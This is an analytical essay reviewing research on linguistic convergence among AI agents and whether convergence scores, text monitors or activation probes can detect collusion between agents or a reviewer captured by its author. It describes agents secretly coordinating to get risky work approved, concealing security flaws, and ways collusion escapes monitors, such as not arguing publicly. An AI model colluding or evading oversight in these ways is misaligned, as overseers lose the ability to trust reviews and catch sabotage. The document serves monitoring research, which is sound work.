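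Suppose an agent comments on a post about database backups, and the average similarity of its writing to that post rises from 0.20 before the comment to 0.25 after. The post may have influenced the agent, but the rise could also have come from a large outage that day that got the whole site talking about backups. In that case, the agent might have moved just as far toward a post it never answered. The researchers therefore repeated the calculation with random posts from the same day that the agent had not commented on.

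The changes centred on zero and largely overlapped with this baseline. Comparing n-grams instead of meaning gave the same result. Votes made no difference either, since agents' next ten posts moved no closer to their most popular recent posts than to their least popular ones.

This design can detect a lasting change but would probably miss a brief one. If the agent's next post became more similar to the target by 0.10 and its later posts didn't change, the average similarity over 20 posts would rise by only 0.005. The comparison also leaves out the comment itself, the only text the agent certainly wrote with the target post in its context. Agents that commented at all wrote about 100 comments each on average, so the posts before and after any one comment may also reflect many other comments.

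Selection can hide influence as well as make it appear where there is none. An agent is most likely to comment on a post about backups when it is already writing about backups. Commenting may keep it on that subject when it would otherwise have moved on, but because its subject doesn't change, the post appears to have had no effect. *A Bayesian Approach to Estimate Causal Peer Influence* (2024), which studied advice among teachers, also found that ignoring hidden similarities between people can make influence look too large or too small.

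In *MoltNet*, Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026) reached a different conclusion using data from Moltbook's first month. They looked for recurring kinds of post in 189 communities, and a language model judged that 130 of them had a clear norm. They conclude that agents converge on the norms of their community. But members could write similar posts because their owners gave them similar instructions. Some of the norms were also just required formats, since 57% of all posts in the data were entries in a token-trading scheme with a fixed layout.

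Feng and colleagues also found that the average similarity between agents' writing and their public descriptions of themselves fell from 0.509 on the first day to 0.476 by the seventh. This shows that the agents' writing changed, but not that it became more like anyone else's.

### Communities that converge although their members don't

Daming Li and colleagues used a much longer record, with 3.1 million posts over 100 days. They analysed 42 communities that were large and active enough to follow week to week, and left out the general forum because it had no particular subject.

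The average similarity between posts rose by about 0.004 a week within these communities, but fell by 0.003 a week among posts drawn at random from all 42. Similarity rose significantly in 12 communities and fell significantly in eight, including the one where agents introduce themselves. The communities' vocabularies also became less alike, with the average Jensen-Shannon divergence between them rising from 0.39 to 0.52. Some of that rise could be due to chance if communities posted less in later weeks, because smaller samples differ more.

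A community can converge even if none of its members changes, so members of the converging communities may not have been adapting to each other. In this invented example, each number is the percentage of an agent's sentences that begin with "if".

| | Community A | Community B |
|---|---|---|
| Members at first | 10, 20, 60 | 20, 60, 70 |
| Members later | 10, 20, 20 | 60, 60, 70 |
| Average gap between members | 33, then 7 | 33, then 7 |
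| Community average | 30, then 17 | 50, then 63 |

The only change was that one agent from each community moved to the other. Writing within each community became more alike, and the two communities became more distinct from each other, as on Moltbook, yet every agent writes exactly as it did before. This also happens without agents switching communities if those who fit poorly leave and those who join fit well.

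To distinguish this from adaptation, Daming Li and colleagues followed the agents that were active in at least 10 of the 18 weeks. If agents adapt to their community, those that stay longest should converge most. In most of the 31 communities with enough of these agents, their similarity stayed flat or fell. No community that had converged overall showed significant convergence among its long-standing members.

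The researchers instead attribute the convergence to which agents join a community and which stay. An agent's first post in a community had a similarity of 0.47 to that community's average, compared with 0.34 to the average of a randomly chosen other community. Agents whose posts were more typical of their community also stayed active longer, an average of 3.69 weeks compared with 3.40.

The second effect is small, about two days, and an agent may stop posting because its owner has lost interest. Votes are unlikely to explain it, since an increase of 0.1 in a post's similarity to the community's average went with a score only about 3% higher.

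The study also found that the communities with the most turnover converged more slowly. They should have converged fastest if communities converge because better-matched agents replace the others. Newcomers to these communities may have been a more mixed group, or turnover may not be the main cause of convergence.

The stable cohort is also a smaller sample, so a weak trend would be harder to detect. An agent that adapted completely in its first week would show no trend afterwards, just as GPT-4o did most of its adapting to users in its first reply.

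In data running to mid-June, Lai and colleagues found that individual agents did change. They measured how much each agent's posts and comments differed from one another and from the most similar ones by other agents. Over an agent's first four weeks, the average distance between its own texts fell by 0.013 a week, while the distance to other agents' most similar texts fell by only 0.0024 a week, from about 0.32. Reddit users showed no such decline.

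Among the 2,612 agents observed for at least four weeks, 65% became less varied but only 45% moved closer to other agents. When the researchers compared older and newer agents in the same week, the convergence with others was weaker and could have been due to chance. These agents mainly began to repeat themselves. Two agents on the same model might do this by returning to the same favourite subjects, as copies do in self-play, even if neither had read the other's posts.

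### Why observation can't separate influence from selection

Researchers knew of this problem long before Moltbook. Shalizi and Thomas (2010), in *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies*, showed that researchers generally cannot separate influence from selection using only data on who is connected to whom and how each person behaves over time. For example, if two friends both jump off a bridge, one may have copied the other, or they may have become friends because they both like jumping off bridges.

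Ian might jump after Joey does because Joey inspired him. But suppose they became friends because they both like roller coasters, and they like roller coasters because they both seek thrills. Joey's jump is evidence that he seeks thrills. Since they are friends, it is also evidence that Ian does, and thrill-seekers are more likely to jump. Joey's behaviour therefore predicts Ian's later behaviour even if Ian never hears about the jump. Controlling for Ian's earlier behaviour doesn't solve the problem, because that behaviour is an imperfect measure of how much he seeks thrills.

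On Moltbook, much of what leads agents to join the same communities and write about the same things is in SOUL.md, a file that people other than the agent's owner usually can't see. If two owners tell their agents to care about computer security, both agents may join the security community. One may write about a new vulnerability on Monday and the other on Tuesday without having read the first post.

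Even the direction of an apparent effect can mislead. Researchers had argued that it is a sign of influence if you name someone as a friend who doesn't name you, and their behaviour predicts yours better than yours predicts theirs. Shalizi and Thomas simulated networks of 400 people who did not influence each other, but who tended to befriend similar people and to name friends with a middling level of a hidden trait. In about 77% of 5,000 simulations, the difference between the estimated effects was in the direction that would suggest influence, compared with the 50% expected from an unbiased test. An observer could be misled in the same way if a planner agent's style predicts a reviewer agent's better than the reverse, but a company had paired them for a reason that also affects how they write.

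Several designs can help, and the most direct is to measure the hidden traits. This is easier with agents than with people because so much of an agent's character is in its files. Daming Li and colleagues did not have those files but had public descriptions for 80% of the agents. These descriptions explained only 5.6% of the variation in how well newcomers matched their community. The researchers conclude that newcomers match their communities for reasons beyond their stated interests, though the agents' private instructions could account for much of the remaining variation.

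Researchers can sometimes infer hidden traits from the network. Shalizi and McFowland (2016), in *Estimating Causal Peer Influence in Homophilous Social Networks by Inferring Latent Locations*, proved that this works if connections form in certain ways, such as when people belong to hidden groups that determine how likely they are to connect. It may work badly on Moltbook, where Feng and colleagues found that 85.6% of agents took part in only one community, so an agent's connections may be weak evidence of its traits.

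Shalizi and Thomas suggest another method, which doesn't use the connections between people. Researchers divide everyone into two random halves, test whether the past behaviour of one half predicts the later behaviour of the other, and repeat this with many divisions. If people's hidden traits affect others only through their behaviour, the predictions should beat chance on average only when there is influence. But the test needs a lot of data, because most people in one half have no connection to most people in the other.

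The best solution is to randomize what each agent sees. Usman and Williamson (2026) came close to this in *Peer-Voted LLM-Agent Stress Tests Find Feed-Induced Lexical Convergence*, in which groups of 12 agents wrote short posts about platform policy over six rounds. In one condition, the agents saw only the topic. In the other, from the second round on, each agent also saw five posts from its group's previous round, ranked by the group's votes. The researchers used the same models, topics and random seeds in both conditions and registered their plan in advance. The agents could not choose whom to read because the researchers formed the groups.

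Seeing the other agents' posts made the final posts slightly more alike. Similarity rose by 0.008 in four small open models and by 0.011 in three larger ones, on a word-overlap scale from 0 to 1 that gives more weight to rarer words. It rose in six of the seven models. This is clear evidence that the posts influenced wording, but it does not show that opinions changed too. In the small models, agents on one side of the question were 3.9 percentage points less likely to stay there, and the result for the larger models was inconclusive.

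### What remains when the text is gone

In Usman and Williamson's experiment, each agent still had the other agents' posts in its input when it wrote its final post. In the conversations between models, each reply could also draw on everything said so far. On Moltbook, an agent usually writes its next post in a new session, without the text it read in the last one. This may be why agents converge within minutes in a laboratory but show little sign of converging over days or weeks on the site. A model's parameters don't change while it reads, so once other agents' words leave its input, there may be nothing left to affect what it writes.

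Dube and colleagues add another, weaker reason. In the agent they examined, instructions, tool descriptions and other fixed material took up about 25,300 tokens, so a typical 200-token post made up less than 0.8% of what the model read. But a short text can still have a large effect. For example, a one-line question at the end of a long set of instructions determines what the answer is about.

Newcomers may match their communities because they copy what they have just read, then lose that text between sessions. An agent usually reads some of a community's posts before it writes there, so if it copies them, its first post will already resemble the community's. If it does the same on each visit, its later posts will resemble the community's about as much as the first did. Copying without memory would produce both of Daming Li and colleagues' main results, the high similarity on arrival and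 the lack of any trend afterwards. Comparing a newcomer's post with posts from a random other community can't rule this out, because the newcomer had probably not just been reading that community. Researchers could check by having each newcomer write one post before it sees the community and another after.

A phrase can also last in a community without any agent remembering it. One agent reads "the rollback path is load-bearing" and repeats it in a post, which another agent reads and repeats the next day. Dube and colleagues describe Moltbook as evolving through such cycles of reuse. The event study would probably not detect these cycles, because each agent might use the phrase only once.

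It is not yet known whether agents with better memory would converge more. On Chirper.ai, an older social network for AI agents, each agent has a record of its own past posts and actions. Hashemi and Macy (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics*, followed 32,000 of its agents for about a year and found that similarity between connected agents increased about sixfold. The increase also appeared among 4,805 agents whose owners gave them no backstory, so it did not depend on similar starting instructions.

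Hashemi and Macy call this consistent with social influence, and the data don't support a stronger claim. Agents were already 1.91 times as likely to follow similar agents as random ones, and pairs that became less similar may have disconnected, leaving the more similar pairs in the average. Agents' posts also drifted away from their backstories over time. If they all drifted toward the subjects their models tend to write about, connected agents would become more alike whether or not they influenced each other. Chirper.ai and Moltbook differ in too many ways besides memory for a comparison between them to show its effect.

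An experiment could vary only the agent's memory. In the migration example, after the reviewer finishes its work with the planner, the company could give it an unrelated plan by someone else, once with its saved notes and once without. If the reviewer writes about "load-bearing" parts and "gating the cutover" only when it has its notes, the planner's language has persisted through those notes, which the company can read. If the phrases also appear without the notes, they probably come from the reviewer's own habits or from the new plan.

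## Could convergence expose secret cooperation or a captured reviewer?

Agents can also pass phrases to each other through a private channel. Suppose the planner and the reviewer secretly agree to get a risky migration approved and to call the missing backup test "a documentation gap". If both then use that phrase in public, an observer may notice shared wording that did not come from the task.

A captured reviewer might leave a different trace, such as starting to call skipped tests "deferred coverage" because the coding agent it reviews does. A reviewer that uses this phrase has already accepted that someone will write the tests later.

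Both arguments assume that cooperation makes agents sound alike, but colluding agents can take different roles. If the reviewer raises two harmless objections and the planner concedes them, the approval looks more independent, and their wording may differ more than usual. Honest agents also share plenty of vocabulary. Two that privately discuss a real defect will probably use the same phrases in the public discussion. Convergence is therefore evidence of collusion only to the extent that it appears more often among colluders than among honest agents.

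### Airlines and "capacity discipline"

Courts have faced a similar problem with companies. US airlines hold public quarterly calls where executives discuss results with financial analysts. On many calls, they promised "capacity discipline", meaning restraint in how many seats they offered. Customers who sued American, Delta, Southwest and United in 2015 alleged that the airlines used such statements to coordinate cuts in seats and keep fares high.

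Aryal, Ciliberto and Leyden (2021), in *Coordinated Capacity Reductions and Public Communication in the Airline Industry*, tested this with call transcripts from 11 airlines between 2002 and 2016. They searched for the phrase "capacity discipline". They also read 248 transcripts that mentioned capacity together with demand or GDP, and counted the 105 that all three thought expressed the same idea. Capacity discipline came up in 40.9% of the 320 calls by legacy carriers (older national airlines such as Delta and United), but in only 7–12% of calls by other airlines.

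They then compared these statements with the number of seats offered on each route over the next three months. When every legacy carrier on a route had talked about capacity discipline, airlines offered 2.02% fewer seats there, after adjusting for differences between routes, airlines and periods. For comparison, capacity changed by an average of 3.67% on routes where several legacy carriers competed but had not all made such statements.

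Seats did not fall when only one carrier spoke, or on routes that a single airline served. They should have fallen in both cases if executives had only been telling investors that they expected weak demand. Seats also did not fall when all but one of the legacy carriers on a route had spoken. A legacy carrier that had stayed silent kept its seats even when all its legacy rivals on the route had promised discipline.

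Shared wording alone would have been poor evidence, because executives used it in two calls out of five. It was informative because the researchers could compare it with what the airlines did, including on routes where they had nobody to collude with. The study measured shared use of an idea, not convergence. It treated all the statements in a quarter as simultaneous, so it can't show which airline the others followed. An average difference of 2% across more than 800,000 monthly observations also can't show that the airlines on any particular route colluded.

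Skift (2023) reports that Delta and United called the cuts a legitimate response to weaker demand, rising fuel prices and the 2008 financial crisis. American and Southwest settled, but in September 2023 the judge allowed the case against Delta and United to continue. According to Courthouse News, the judge found "a fair amount of circumstantial evidence" of a conspiracy and wrote that the airlines had practised capacity discipline "admittedly and openly". The dispute was therefore about whether they had coordinated it. MLex's *United, Delta denied quick appeal in US price-fixing case over domestic airfare* (2025) reports that the judge later refused the two airlines an immediate appeal.

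Longer copied passages are better evidence of where a text came from. If a state law repeats several paragraphs of a lobbying group's earlier model bill, legislators almost certainly took them from the group. But legislators who already agreed with the group had the most reason to use its draft, so the copying doesn't show that anyone changed their mind. A judge whose opinion repeats a lawyer's brief may have been persuaded by it, or may have reached the same decision independently and found the wording convenient. Copying can also point to common control, as when dozens of social media accounts post the same odd sentence within a minute, although these may be genuine supporters of a campaign repeating its slogan.

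### A test with colluders, refusers and honest partners

Researchers can assign some agents to collude and then test which monitors detect it. Mohsin and Rahman (2026), in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, simulated committees of three to eight agents, all running on Qwen3-14B. Each committee publicly discussed two options for four rounds and then voted. The evidence supported one of the options. In 1,000 episodes, one or more agents received a secret brief to steer the committee toward the other option, the target, without being noticed. Multiple colluders could also exchange private messages. The monitors saw neither the briefs nor these messages. The researchers counted an episode as a success if every colluder voted for the target, which happened in 412 episodes.

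For comparison, they ran 1,900 innocent episodes, many of which resembled collusion in some way:

| Episodes | What happened |
|---|---|
| 700 | No agent received a special brief |
| 600 | Some agents coordinated honestly, usually in private, to make sure the committee examined the evidence |
| 300 | Some agents received the collusion brief with a note that they had decided against it, and did not take part |
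| 150 | Some agents had an interest in the target that they could declare openly |
| 150 | The chair publicly told the committee that cost and deadlines favoured the target |

A monitor that reacts only to private conversation, secret instructions or support for the target should raise false alarms on at least one of these groups.

Recall is the share of real collusion attempts that a monitor catches, and the false-alarm rate is the share of innocent episodes that it flags. A monitor gives each episode a score and flags those above a threshold. With a higher threshold, it raises fewer false alarms but misses more collusion. Mohsin and Rahman therefore mainly report recall at a fixed false-alarm rate of 1%, which here allows 19 false alarms.

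They also report the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which combines the results for all thresholds. It is the probability that a randomly chosen collusive episode scores higher than a randomly chosen innocent one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

The table compares probes, which are small classifiers trained on a model's internal activations, with monitors that read text. All of them scored the episodes before the vote.

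| Monitor | Recall at 1% false alarms | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Reader of each agent's public positions | 5% | 0.68 |
| Qwen3-14B as a judge of the conversation | 10% | 0.67 |
| Classifier based on words and word pairs | 20% | 0.68 |
| Mistral-Small-24B as a judge of the conversation | 25% | 0.67 |
| Existing probe from an earlier benchmark | 7% | 0.76 |
| Probe trained on agents that chose freely whether to collude | 45% | 0.91 |
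| Probe trained on colluders and all the innocent groups | 86% | 0.99 |

The four monitors that read text have almost the same AUROC, but at a 1% false alarm rate the best catches five times as many attempts as the worst. AUROC takes every threshold into account, including ones that would flag half of all innocent groups, so it is a poor guide to how a monitor performs when false alarms have to be rare.

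### Three ways to overestimate a monitor

Scoring an episode after the vote is a mistake because the data already contain the outcome. Mohsin and Rahman show that a rule that flags any episode with a vote for the target reaches an AUROC of 0.990 after the vote but catches nothing before it. The two judges' AUROC also fell, from 0.97 after the vote to 0.67 before it. The researchers therefore scored every attempt before the vote, whether or not it succeeded.

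A convergence score could have the same flaw. Agents that vote for the same option will probably justify it in similar words, so a score based on the whole transcript would partly measure how they voted.

Another mistake is to confuse an instruction to collude with a decision to do so. In earlier tests, every colluder had received such an instruction and no honest agent had, so a probe could succeed by detecting the instruction. When Mohsin and Rahman trained a probe this way on their own data, it couldn't distinguish colluders from agents that had received the instruction but refused (AUROC 0.46). Their reconstruction of another published detector flagged 88% of colluders, but also 85% of refusers and 76% of honest coordinators.

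A new probe, trained on data that included refusers, separated them from colluders perfectly, but it could have been detecting the note in the refusers' prompts. To test this, the researchers removed the briefs and private messages from the agents' input and scored the same public messages again. The AUROC fell from 1.00 to 0.61. In similar tests with a code-review task and two other models, it fell to between 0.75 and 0.80. The briefs therefore supplied most of the signal, although removing them also gave the probe inputs unlike its training data.

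In some episodes, the colluders neither made a private deal nor voted for the target, as their brief required. The probe still flagged 59% of these episodes, compared with 90% of those in which the colluders did act on their brief.

This control would matter even more for a convergence score, because two agents with the same brief might both repeat its phrases in public even if one of them has refused to collude. Comparing colluders with refusers would test whether shared wording reflects a decision to collude or just the shared brief. A comparison with honest coordinators would show how much of it comes from talking in private.

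Message length could be misleading here, as it was in the studies of power. A classifier given only message length, speaking position, number of messages and committee size reached an AUROC of 0.88 at distinguishing colluders from agents with no special brief, but only 0.54 at distinguishing colluders from refusers.

The third mistake is to blame a text monitor for missing evidence that the text didn't contain. In 57% of attempts, no colluder argued for the target in public before the vote. To find out how much anyone could detect from the agents' public positions, Mohsin and Rahman had another model label which option each message supported. They checked 60 of the labels against the majority view of three people, and 97% matched. They then trained a classifier on every agent's position in every round. It caught 5% of all attempts, but missed every attempt in which no colluder had publicly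 argued for the target.

Most of those quieter attempts failed. In 81% of the successful attempts, at least one colluder argued for the target, so when collusion changed the result, the transcript usually contained an argument that a reader could examine. In the code-review task, where agents decided whether to approve a flawed change, the same kind of reader caught 36% of attempts.

### What the words added

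The word classifier and the better judge both beat the reader of public positions, which Mohsin and Rahman treat as an upper limit for monitors that use the public record. The 95% confidence interval for recall is 15–22% for the word classifier and 3–10% for the reader of positions. The agents' wording therefore contained some evidence of collusion that their positions did not.

That evidence may not have been convergence, which the study didn't test. The word classifier scored each agent's messages separately, so it couldn't detect two agents using the same phrase. The judges read the whole conversation but were instructed not to count similar phrasing as evidence. That instruction was reasonable because honest agents also copy each other, but it means the judges' recall of 10% and 25% doesn't show how useful similar phrasing would have been.

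A convergence score might detect the kind of cooperation seen in one of the transcripts. Two members of a committee on voting software privately plan to play down its security flaws. One proposes describing their preferred option as "both technically and operationally prudent", and the other then uses exactly those words in public.

The monitor could not see the private message, so it could notice the match only if both agents used the phrase in public. Even then, the second agent could have copied the first, because the agents spoke in a fixed order and saw all earlier messages. Researchers could rule this out by having agents write their opening statements without seeing anyone else's. Copies of one model might still choose the same words independently, so researchers would need to measure how often that happens in the honest groups.

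Mohsin and Rahman have published their episodes, so others could calculate convergence scores for the colluders, the refusers and the honest coordinators. A difference between the colluders and the honest coordinators would be the most useful result, since both had private conversations.

### The decision to collude

The same study looked for signs of the decision to collude. In 900 further episodes, agents received the collusion brief and could accept or refuse it, and 1,802 agents joined in while 560 refused. Because all had the same brief, a probe trained on their choices couldn't succeed by detecting the brief. The probe still distinguished colluders from refusers after the researchers removed the brief, with an AUROC of 0.73.

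However, its best version caught only 45% of attempts when used as a monitor with a 1% false alarm rate. Honest coordinators caused its worst false alarms, and the researchers think it detects private agreement more than secret intent. So honest cooperation is hard to separate from collusion even with access to a model's internal activations.

Agents may also collude because of their training, without being told to. To test this, Mohsin and Rahman trained some agents on colluders' replies so that they pursued the target without instructions. The probe trained on colluders and all the innocent groups distinguished these agents from agents trained on honest replies with an AUROC of 0.995. A classifier given only their public words reached 0.81. But the probe's threshold didn't transfer. It flagged every collusive group, but also 21% of groups whose agents had been trained on honest replies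 and 28% of groups with no such training.

These agents were small models in scenarios one person wrote, and in most cases of collusion they had been told to collude. The researchers did not test the largest commercial models as judges, so 25% may be well below what a current frontier model could catch by reading the transcript.

### What transcripts and model internals reveal

Mohsin and Rahman took their committee scenarios from NARCBench, a benchmark that Rose, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*. One NARCBench task, a card game, tests monitors on coordination that agents can hide from anyone who reads only the text. The best probe for each of four models reached an AUROC of 0.99 to 1.00. Claude Sonnet, which read transcripts and was given examples from the committee task, caught 11 of 20 collusive runs.

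The probes did less well on other tasks, such as sabotaging code reviews and slanting news reports. On these tasks, the best method caught 38% of collusive runs at a 1% false alarm rate in the only model for which the paper reports this figure. This estimate is rough because there were only 36 innocent runs, so a 1% rate allowed no false alarms.

One of the methods averages the similarity between each pair of agents' internal activations, much like a convergence score. In the card game, this separated collusive from honest runs perfectly in the same model. But Rose and colleagues expected hidden coordination to disrupt the usual similarity between agents, not increase it. A monitor that flagged only unusually high similarity could therefore miss collusion that made agents less alike.

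The researchers also studied agents that nobody had told to collude. Pairs of agents reviewed each other's work, but a software bug kept their messages too short for a proper check. In 229 of 480 rounds, the researchers counted at least one agent as colluding because of how it judged its partner's work. A Claude model found that an agent put the coordination into words in only two of those rounds. Rose and colleagues acknowledge that the agents may have shown poor judgement instead of colluding deliberately. Their probes reached AUROCs of only 0.49 to 0.73 on this task.

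Mohsin and Rahman got almost the opposite result on episodes that the designers of this set-up released. The agents in those episodes discussed their collusion openly, and a simple word classifier reached 0.89 while the probe was at chance. How much a transcript reveals varies between models and tasks, even when nobody instructs the agents to collude.

### Reviewers that were similar from the start

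Agents that approve each other's work too easily may have been similar before they interacted. Most research on bias in AI judges is about this existing similarity, which differs from capture because the interaction has not changed the judge.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, had nine models judge answers from 39 models to difficult exam questions, without an answer key. They measured similarity by how often two models gave the same answers, including the same wrong ones, beyond what their accuracy would produce by chance:

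similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

For example, suppose two models each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly and spread their mistakes evenly over the other three options. By chance, they would agree on about 65% of questions. If they actually agree on 75%, their similarity is 0.28.

Judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. This was partly because the more similar models were also more accurate, but a correlation of 0.35 to 0.65 remained after the researchers controlled for accuracy. A judge that makes the same mistake as the model it is judging will mark the wrong answer as correct, so the correlation can arise even if the judge doesn't recognise or favour similar models.

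Judges also seem to prefer their own answers. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026), eight current models answered 620 questions from practising doctors, then ranked all the answers with authorship hidden. Each model ranked its own answers higher than the other seven did, by an average of 1.22 places. Differences in quality can't explain this gap, because it compares rankings of the same answers, but differences in standards could. If a model's standards favour long, cautious answers, it will write such answers and also rank them highly.

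Some apparent self-preference comes from judges that can't tell which answer is right. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, compared how often a judge chose its own inferior answer with how often it chose another model's equally inferior one. On one set of open-ended questions, Qwen 2.5 7B gave its own inferior answers an average 37.6% probability of being better, only 4.9 percentage points more than it gave other models' inferior answers. With this baseline, about half of the earlier findings the researchers re-examined were no longer statistically significant.

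A suitable baseline can also reveal bias that a simpler comparison hides. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) studied four model families, with no judge assessing its own answers. When each judge's support for its own family was compared with its support for the others, Qwen looked strongly biased and Yi almost neutral. But this comparison mixed bias with answer quality, since Qwen's answers were the best and Yi's the worst. Comparing how different judges treated the same family's answers showed the same bias for Qwen and Yi, 7.6 percentage points. Across the four families, the bias ranged from 3.4 to 8.4 points.

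This bias was associated with how predictable the judge found the text, but not with the general similarity between the judge's and the candidate's text, measured with embeddings. On average, judges assigned tokens from their own family about twice the probability they assigned to tokens from other families. Accounting for this predictability reduced the estimated family effect by 61%. Predictability may not cause the bias, but it suggests one way that exposure could lead to capture. Models usually find a phrase easier to predict after reading it, so a reviewer with many of the coding agent's earlier messages in its context might start to favour that agent's wording, though Awuni and colleagues did not test this.

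In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) avoided differences in wording by having judges score selections instead of generated text. Self-preference disappeared when the judges didn't know who had made each selection. It returned when the researchers labelled a selection as the judge's own, even falsely, and judges gave lower scores to selections labelled as someone else's. Together with Ansari and colleagues' results, this suggests that wording and labels can each produce a preference without the other.

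A reviewer can give high scores without favoring any particular author. In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026), three AI agents reviewed the same 117 papers, which they had written themselves. Kimi Code gave an average score of 5.7 and Codex 2.9, but Kimi Code scored its own papers lower than those of the other two agents. The company in the migration example would therefore need to check whether its reviewer is lenient with one author in particular, not just how often it approves work.

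### Reviewers that change during a review

None of these studies measured whether a judge moved toward an author over time. Ansari and colleagues also had models judge conversations with simulated patients after two, four, six and eight turns, and self-preference did not clearly change with length. But the judges scored finished conversations and never talked to their authors, so this result provides little evidence about capture.

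*Guiding LLM Peer Reviewers* (2026) comes closer because it changed what AI reviewers knew and measured both their scores and their language. The reviewers assessed each paper twice, the second time with a suggested score as guidance. When a reviewer had first scored a paper lower than human reviewers did, the balance of strengths over weaknesses in its review rose by 0.125 if it corrected the score, but by only 0.022 if the score stayed too low.

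Here, a reviewer's language and decision changed together. However, the guidance came from the researchers rather than the author, and the study measured how positive the reviews were, not whether they borrowed anyone's phrases. A reviewer that raises its score also has to justify it with a more favourable review, so the change in language might have followed the change in score.

An author's wording can affect a reviewer's decision too. *Style over Substance?* (2026) found that AI reviewers often changed their decision to accept or reject a paper when researchers rewrote it in more confident language without changing its content. Li and colleagues' rewrites in Werewolf had little or no detectable effect on votes and trust, so this kind of influence may depend on the task or the type of rewriting. A reviewer could also be influenced by confident language without starting to use it.

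Convergence may also occur because the author adapts to the reviewer. *Defensive Writing in GPT Models* (2026) points out that a model asked to anticipate criticism can change its claims before any reviewer sees them. If the coding agent learns to describe skipped tests in the terms its reviewer prefers, the two will sound more alike, and the reviewer may approve weaker work even though the reviewer itself hasn't changed.

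To test for capture, the company could give the same submissions, some with known faults, to its experienced reviewer and to a fresh copy with no memory of the coding agent. It should include work by unfamiliar authors and hide who wrote what in some tests. If the experienced reviewer approved more faulty work than the fresh copy, but only when the coding agent had written it, their shared history would be the likely cause. The company could then check whether phrases such as "deferred coverage" in the experienced reviewer's reviews predicted those mistakes. If the reviewer used the phrases just as often when it correctly rejected faulty work, they would suggest familiarity with the coding agent, not capture.

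## Would a convergence score work as a cheap monitor?

A company that runs thousands of agent conversations a day can't have people read them all. Even a weak convergence score might be worth having if it cost almost nothing and helped the company decide which conversations to investigate. Its value would also depend on what the alternatives cost and how many false alarms it raised.

### What each method costs

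A program can count function words or shared phrases without calling a model. Embeddings need a small model, such as OpenAI's *text-embedding-3-small*, which costs $0.02 per million tokens. A language model that reads transcripts costs more. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) calculates that cost using separate prices for the tokens the model reads and the tokens it writes.

Suppose the company has 100,000 conversations of 5,000 tokens each, and a reading model writes a 200-token verdict on each. The table uses the standard prices in OpenAI's *Flagship models*.

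| Method | Model fees for 100,000 conversations |
|---|---|
| Counting words or phrases | None |
| Embeddings | $10 |
| GPT-6 Luna reads every conversation | $60 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol reads every conversation | $1,200 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra reads every conversation | $4,800 |

Counting words instead of using OpenAI's Luna would save the company only $60. How well Luna would detect deference or collusion is unknown, so the company might need a larger model. A convergence score saves much money only if the alternative is an expensive model or a person.

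Probes can take even less computation than a model that reads the text. Guan, Chen and Pan (2026), in *When Do Model Internals Help?*, estimated that a small text monitor needed about 760,000 times as much extra computation as a probe, because the probe reuses activations that the monitored model has already produced. The company loses this advantage if it has to run the text through another model to get activations. If its agents run on a closed model, it can't see their activations.

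### The hidden cost of baselines

The company also needs baselines, which differ with the two models, their instructions and the task.

In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, Gao (2026) calculates that an operator needs at least 59 independent innocent cases to set a threshold and be 95% confident that no more than 5% of innocent cases will exceed it. By the same formula, a limit of 1% requires 299.

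Suppose the company uses four models, each with any of three sets of instructions. Its 12 kinds of agent can form 78 pairs, including pairs of the same kind. With five kinds of task, there are 390 combinations. Setting a separate 1% threshold for each would take 116,610 innocent conversations, which is more than the number of conversations the company wants to monitor. If GPT-6.2 Sol wrote them all, its output alone would cost about $5,800, nearly five times as much as having Sol read every real conversation.

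The company could use old conversations instead, if it had good reason to think they were innocent. It could also set one threshold for several similar combinations, but then agents that naturally write alike would trigger most of the alarms. A model that reads transcripts needs a threshold too, though its results should depend less on how each pair normally writes.

The cost of baselines has already limited one study, in which Ko and Geiping ran Claude Opus 4.5 only in self-play and for 10 turns instead of 20.

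### Why most alarms would be false

Collusion is probably rare, so most of a monitor's alarms could be false even if the monitor is fairly accurate. The figures in this table are invented and assume that 100 of the 100,000 conversations are collusive.

| | Looser threshold | Stricter threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 60% | 30% |
| False-alarm rate | 5% | 1% |
| Collusive conversations flagged | 60 | 30 |
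| Innocent conversations flagged | 4,995 | 999 |
| Alarms that are right | 1.2% | 2.9% |

With the looser threshold, someone who spent ten minutes on each alarm would need more than 840 hours to find 60 of the 100 cases. The stricter threshold would take about 170 hours but miss 70 cases.

A score with 60% recall would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.06% for half of its alarms to be right. Setting a threshold for that rate would take about 5,000 innocent conversations, according to Gao's formula.

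Mohsin and Rahman's strongest probe came closer to being usable, catching 70% of collusion attempts at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. In the company's case, it would flag 70 collusive conversations and about 100 innocent ones, so 41% of its alarms would be correct. But that probe relied mostly on the agents' secret briefs. The word classifier had 20% recall at a 1% false-alarm rate, so about 2% of its alarms would be correct.

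False alarms matter less when deference is common. If 10,000 of the conversations involved deference, the looser threshold would flag 6,000 of them and 4,500 others, so 57% of the alarms would be right. However, a 5% false-alarm rate might not be achievable for deference, because agents persuaded by a good argument may also echo their partners.

### How false alarms multiply

These figures assume that the company scores each conversation once. Scoring it after every message would make a false alarm more likely. Gao calculates that a 5% false-alarm rate per check gives a 40.1% chance of at least one false alarm over ten independent checks. Repeated checks on one conversation use much of the same text, so the real figure would be lower, but the company should still measure false alarms per conversation, not per message.

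Thresholds also tend to raise more false alarms on new data than intended. One of Guan and colleagues' probes was set to flag 5% of safe responses but flagged 19%. When Mohsin and Rahman moved a probe between their committee task and their code-review task, a threshold set for a 1% false-alarm rate produced rates of 2.5% and 4.0%. At a 4% rate, the stricter monitor in the table would flag 3,996 innocent conversations instead of 999.

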